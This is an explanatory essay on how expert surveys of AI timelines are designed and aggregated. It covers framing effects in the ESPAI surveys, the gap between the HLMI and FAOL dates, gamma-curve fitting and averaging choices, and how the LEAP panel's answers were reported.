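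The missing box can explain only part of the gap, because doubts about whether HLMI will ever arrive hardly affect the early dates. A 15% chance of "never" moved the invented respondent's median by six years, but it would move her 10% date by only about half a year. In the survey, even the 10% dates differed by a factor of two.

Some respondents may have misread the fixed-years question. About 200 people in 2023 gave probabilities that fell as the dates got later, which is impossible for a cumulative distribution. They might have thought each date stood for a separate period. If a respondent expects a 20% chance of HLMI in the first 10 years, 30% in the next 10 and 50% in the 20 after that, she should answer 20%, 50% and 100%. If she instead writes 20%, 30% and 50%, her probabilities rise and look valid, but they put HLMI much later than she expects.

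Grace and colleagues removed answers whose three probabilities added up to 100% only if the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere, so some misreadings could remain. If they do, suspiciously many of the answers in the public data should add up to exactly 100%. Testing for anchoring on dates would need a new experiment, such as giving half of the fixed-years group 5, 10 and 20 years instead of 10, 20 and 40.

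### Tasks and occupations

Changing the wording moves the date even further. ESPAI asks some respondents about HLMI and others about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
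| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, since machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet among people who gave dates in 2023, the median 50% date was 20 years away for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

The questions also differ in what they told respondents to assume, but this can't be the main reason for the gap. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so those asked about FAOL may have allowed for wars or other setbacks. For such setbacks alone to lower an estimate from 30% to 2%, a respondent would have to think a progress-stopping disruption more than 90% likely within 20 years.

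The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Before dating FAOL, respondents dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated and dated that too. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add two guesses from their trial interviews in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The word "occupations" may bring physical work to mind more than "tasks" does, and some people may date the actual replacement of workers although the question asks only about feasibility. A survey could test the effect of order by asking half of the FAOL group about specific jobs after the FAOL question instead of before it.

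ESPAI also gets a date in a third, cruder way. It asks researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area has covered since they joined it, then assumes that progress continues at the same rate. In 2023, the median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This supports the earlier date only loosely, since some areas could reach human level long before machines can do everything.

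Articles that report a date from the 2023 survey usually give only the earlier one, for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

The form of the question can change estimates of rare events much more than it changed any of these dates. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others, in which college graduates estimated the risk of human extinction from AI. Answers to two versions of the question differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, roughly the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million. According to AI Impacts, the version that produced the lower estimates began with examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning at odds of 1 in 300,000, and asked for answers in the form "1-in-X". Either the examples or the answer format could have lowered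 the estimates.

AI Impacts doubts that the effect would carry over to AI researchers. It knows of only one such result, and survey respondents who had thought more about the effects of advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher estimates of risk than those who had thought less. For dates, the finding matters most when the fixed-years framing is used for a remote possibility, such as full automation of labor (FAOL) within 10 years, for which the median answer was 0%. The fixed-probabilities framing doesn't use any probability below 10%.

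### Which framing is more accurate?

Grace and colleagues say they do not know which framing is more accurate, and give the two equal weight. The laboratory comparisons don't settle the question, but checking forecasts against events could help. The 2023 survey allows such a check because it asked about 39 narrower tasks in both framings, its data are public, and AI systems have since accomplished some of those tasks.

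A fair test of the two framings counts the milestones that haven't arrived as well as those that have. Suppose the fixed-probabilities group gave each of ten milestones a 60% chance of arriving by now, and the fixed-years group gave each 30%. If only the arrivals counted, the 60% forecasts would always look better, however many milestones were still missing. The Brier score counts both. It is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the milestone arrived and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If four of the ten milestones arrived, the 60% forecasts would score 0.28 and the 30% forecasts 0.25, so the later dates would do better. If five arrived, the scores would be 0.26 and 0.29, and the earlier dates would do better.

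The 2016 forecasts implied that AI would reach about 3.9 of the milestones by January 2022, but *Forecasting AI Progress* found that it had reached only two. If anything, the researchers had been too optimistic, although the difference was within the range of chance. This comparison pooled the two framings of the question. Both milestones were reached earlier than forecast. Systems beat the human benchmark on Atari games in 2020, when the forecast had given a 50% chance by late 2033, and beat top poker players in 2019, about two years before the 50% date. Judging the forecasts by these two milestones alone would be misleading, because it would make the researchers look too cautious.

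Splitting the forecasts by framing would be straightforward, but deciding which milestones count as missed is harder. The 2016 and 2023 surveys asked when a task would be feasible for a well-resourced lab, whether or not any lab tried it. *Forecasting AI Progress* notes that recent language models might already have met several milestones that nobody had tested. In 2016, researchers expected beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds to be the first milestone AI reached. AI still had not done so by 2022, perhaps because no large lab had tried. Recording untested tasks as failures would unfairly favour the framing with later dates.

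Even a careful score would cover only the first few years of each curve. It would also rest on fewer than 39 independent results, even though there are 39 tasks, because one general advance in AI can bring many milestones forward at once. A framing that scored better on the laundry and pop-song tasks might still score worse on HLMI, where the two groups' 50% dates are 2040 and 2057.

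## How do a few answers per person become one published forecast?

Grace and colleagues calculated the headline date of 2047 for HLMI from about 1,700 people's answers. They drew a complete cumulative distribution for each person and then averaged the curves. They needed whole curves because half the sample had given dates and the other half had given probabilities, which can't be averaged together. A curve gives a probability for every date, so the curves from both halves can be averaged.

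Before combining the answers to the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues discarded about 1,350 of the 17,793 sets, mostly because they were incomplete or had falling probabilities. Where the question asked for a number of years, they treated answers between 2000 and 3000 as calendar years. They entered "never" as 100,000,000 years, whereas in 2022 they had used the latest year that any other respondent gave.

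### Fitting a curve to three points

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ (in years). If t is the number of years after the survey, the cumulative curve is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, integrated from x = 0 to x = t/θ,

where Γ(k) is the constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. When k is a whole number, the curve describes the wait for k stages to finish one after another, each of unpredictable length and averaging θ years. It starts at zero on the day of the survey and has a long late tail. That makes it a better choice than the normal curve, which gave the invented respondent a one in six chance that HLMI had already arrived.

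A computer then looks for the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the person's three answers. If she gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the dates t₁, t₂ and t₃, it minimises the squared error

S = [p₁ − F(t₁)]² + [p₂ − F(t₂)]² + [p₃ − F(t₃)]².

A respondent might give 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 years and 90% at 50 years, which are the medians of the fixed-probabilities group. The best-fitting curve has a shape of about 1.6 and a scale of about 15.5 years. It gives 9.4%, 50.3% and 89.5% at her three dates, so S is about 0.006² + 0.003² + 0.005², or 0.00007. A shape of 1.7 and a scale of 15 years would give 8.1%, 48.3% and 89.1%, making S ten times as large. The best-fitting curve reaches 50% at 19.9 years, very close to her answer of 20.

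### Where the curve misses

A curve with two adjustable numbers can match two answers exactly, but it usually can't match three. Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts in 2024, found one respondent who gave the milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years. On the fitted curve, that chance was 99.98%, so the respondent's one in ten chance of a longer wait had shrunk to about one in 5,000.

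Squared error allows this because it treats a miss of ten percentage points as equally bad anywhere on the curve. A shift from 50% to 60% is a modest change of opinion and a shift from 90% to 99.98% removes nearly all doubt, but each adds about 0.01 to S. Adamczewski found that when the gamma curve could not fit all three answers, it tended to match two and miss the third, which was always the one at 10% or 90%. He informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

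His remedy is to minimise the log loss instead:

L = −Σ [pᵢ ln F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − F(tᵢ))].

This measure penalises false certainty. Compared with a perfect match, moving 90% to 99.98% adds about 0.53 to the loss, while moving 50% to 60% adds about 0.02, so the first error now counts about 26 times as much as the second. Adamczewski also tried smooth curves that pass exactly through all three answers, which he calls flexible distributions. Their formulas are proprietary, but he published the fitted curves.

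Neither change moved the combined forecast much. Adamczewski says he does not fully understand why, since some of the errors in the gamma fits lean in one direction. Part of the explanation must be that most of the fits were good, and it probably also helps that the poor ones did not distort the 50% answers, on which the headline date largely depends. The raw data support his finding. In the fixed-years group, the average probability of HLMI was 34.7% at 20 years and 54.6% at 40 years. A straight line between those points reaches 50% after about 35 years, and the published figure, which uses the gamma curves, is 34 years.

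The choice of curve matters more when the 50% date lies beyond the last date in the question. For FAOL, the median fixed-years answers were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A gamma curve through the last two points reaches 50% after about 160 years, while a lognormal curve, which is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale of time, takes about 230. Both give well under 1% at 10 years, so the answers offer little reason to prefer either. Adamczewski tried several families of curve and saw no dramatic effect on the aggregate, but the FAOL date of 2116 still depends partly on the shape of curves that extend decades past the last date the fixed-years group was asked about.

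Every gamma curve also approaches 100% over time, so a researcher who answers "10 years", "50 years" and "never" is given a curve that treats HLMI as certain to arrive eventually. In a SHELF session she would see the curve and could object, but ESPAI respondents typed numbers into boxes and never saw the curves that analysts fitted to them.

### Averaging the people

With N respondents, the published curve is the mean of their individual curves at each date:

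F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N.

The headline date is the t at which F̄(t), which averages over both framings, reaches 50%. The fixed-probabilities group's own curve reaches 50% after 17 years, the fixed-years group's after 34, and the pooled curve after 24. In 2047, when the pooled curve reaches 50%, the fixed-probabilities group's average is above 50% and the fixed-years group's is below it by about as much. Pooling is reasonable when we don't know which framing is better, but it cancels the bias only if the two groups err in opposite directions. If one framing is sound and the other misleads people, part of the error remains in the pooled date.

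*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, calls 2047 the survey's "median estimate". That year is the median of an average curve, which differs from the median of the respondents' answers. The median answer was 20 years (2043) in one group and 40 years (2063) in the other. Both are later than the dates at which the groups' average curves reach 50%.

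Averaging the respondents' probabilities at each date gives the beliefs of someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right. The average curve is wide because it reflects both the respondents' own uncertainty and their disagreement. The main alternative is to take the median probability at each date. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2035 at 5%, 10% and 75%. The mean is 30% and the median is 10%. If they put the chance by 2080 at 50%, 95% and 99%, the mean is 81% and the median is 95%. Adamczewski found the same pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four of the specific occupations in the survey. The median curve looks more confident because it starts lower and finishes higher than the mean curve.

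For FAOL, the two methods give very different results because opinion is split. In the distributions for 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents is near 0% and another is near 100%. The respondents near 0% keep the mean below 80% until 2843.

Averaging the dates instead of the probabilities hardly works at all. A handful of people who typed "never" raised the mean date for a 50% chance of FAOL to about 784,000 years. The median avoids this problem and gives the same curve whether the analyst takes it over dates or over probabilities. Adamczewski says he believes this is a theorem but has not proved it. The reasoning is short: because no one's curve ever falls, half of the respondents have reached a probability q by date t exactly when the median date for q is t or earlier. (With an even number of people, the two versions can differ slightly, depending on how one splits the middle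 pair.)

Some forecasters prefer a third method, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme opinions. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts, 1% with 10% and 0.1% with 10%. The ordinary mean is nearly the same for both pairs, at 5.5% and 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds is 3.2% for the first and 1.0% for the second. The method fails on the ESPAI data because a single answer of 0% makes the whole result 0%. An analyst could first replace the extreme answers with milder ones, but the result then depends heavily on the cut-off. Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean gives roughly the same result as the geometric mean of odds when every probability below 10% is raised to 10% and every one above 90% is lowered to 90%. Those cut-offs are severe for this survey, which asked half of its respondents for the dates by which they expected a 10% and a 90% chance.

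### One headline date or two?

Adamczewski's summary differs from the published one in three ways that affect the numbers. It uses exact-fit curves, takes the median across people, and combines the HLMI and FAOL answers.

| Method | Milestone | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of gamma curves | HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Mean of gamma curves | FAOL | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| Median of exact-fit curves | HLMI and FAOL combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

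His 50% date is 26 years later than the usual HLMI forecast, and his 80% date is seven years earlier. Nearly all of the 26-year shift comes from combining the two milestones, since he reports that his other choices barely change the 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL when he analyses them separately. The 80% date is earlier, despite the much later FAOL answers, because taking the median narrows the curve. Although the median changes the forecast a lot, he has "very low" confidence in that choice. He has high confidence that exact-fit curves are an improvement, but they have almost no effect on the result.

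He argues for a single figure partly because he treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question. He also thinks one number will become the headline whatever the analysts do, and that publishing two lets readers pick the one that suits them. Of the seven articles he found that gave either date, six quoted only HLMI.

Grace and colleagues report HLMI and FAOL separately because respondents may not regard them as the same event, and because the questions differed in their assumptions and in what came before them. A combined date also hides the survey's most surprising result, that a change of wording moved the forecast by 69 years. And the combined date of 2073 depends on a choice of weighting. Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers so that each milestone counted equally. Without resampling, HLMI would have made up 69% of the total, and the combined date would have been earlier.

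A good argument for combining the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) is that Grace and colleagues already pool the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so they can't object to all pooling. However, those two framings ask about the same event in the same words, and the HLMI and FAOL questions do not. A combined figure is safest when printed beside the separate ones.

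Adamczewski suggests giving the 20% and 80% dates and the spread of opinion, rather than a 50% date alone. The spread is wide, with the middle half of respondents giving automation by 2048 anywhere from a 1% to a 60% chance. The much narrower band around the curve in the published graphs is a 95% confidence interval, which shows only how precisely the survey measured the average. It shrank between 2022 and 2023 because the sample grew, not because researchers agreed more.

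### Asking "whether" before "when"

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). In its eighth wave (20 April to 11 May 2026), panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They then gave dates, assuming this would happen. Under LEAP's definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is easier to achieve than HLMI, which includes physical work.

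According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. If agreement does come by then, the median dates were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%. Multiplying each of these probabilities by 0.8 removes the condition and gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. An overall chance of 50% corresponds to a conditional chance of 62.5%, halfway between the last two points. The overall median is therefore about 2057, seven years later than the conditional median.

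These conversions are approximate, because the median probability of 80% and the median year of 2050 may come from different people. For example, three experts might give AGI a 95%, 80% and 40% chance of arriving before 2100, and an 80%, 20% and 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives before 2100. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' overall chances for 2050 are 76%, 16% and 20%, so the median is 20%. Multiplying the medians is exact if the experts who think AGI more likely also expect it sooner, so that both answers rank the experts in the same order. Otherwise, the analyst has to multiply each person's answers before taking the median.

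Another LEAP question resembles the chip method. Panelists divided 100% probability among the levels of impact AI might have by 2040, using the forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, the experts gave 35% to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10, which leaves 30% for Level 7 and below.

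The levels serve as bins, and percentages replace the chips. No curve has to be fitted, and the average percentages add up to 100%, which medians might not. Because the question covers only one date, it can't produce a timeline, but it gives one point on several timelines. For example, experts on average give a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040. Among people who had also answered in mid-2025, the experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Calculating these means treats each step on the scale as the same size, which is doubtful when the steps run from decades to epochs.

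### Shares reported as probabilities

The institute misreported the answers to one question in LEAP's first wave. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match. The institute reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

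In November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that these figures were not probabilities. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Likewise, a panelist who expects 30% of colleagues to choose "slow" should write 30% whether she is barely confident of that share or almost certain of it.

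The difference can be large. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 25% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. She should expect an average share of 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10%, or 30%. If she writes down the likeliest share instead, her answer is 10%. A reader who sees only her answer can't work back to her 25%.

A co-author defended the report's design by arguing that people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid", but the institute can count the panel's votes in 2030 and reward the panelists who predicted them well. That is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't turn the answers into probabilities. By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Bouchard also complained that even the "slow"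 scenario included household robots that load dishwashers, so people who expected less had no scenario to choose and might anchor on the slow one. The co-author replied that "best matching" also covers slower progress, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

The AGI question in the eighth wave also depends on the panel's later verdict, but it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, so its 80% is a probability. Its dates are for that agreement, and they will be later than the arrival of AGI if the panel is slow to recognise it.
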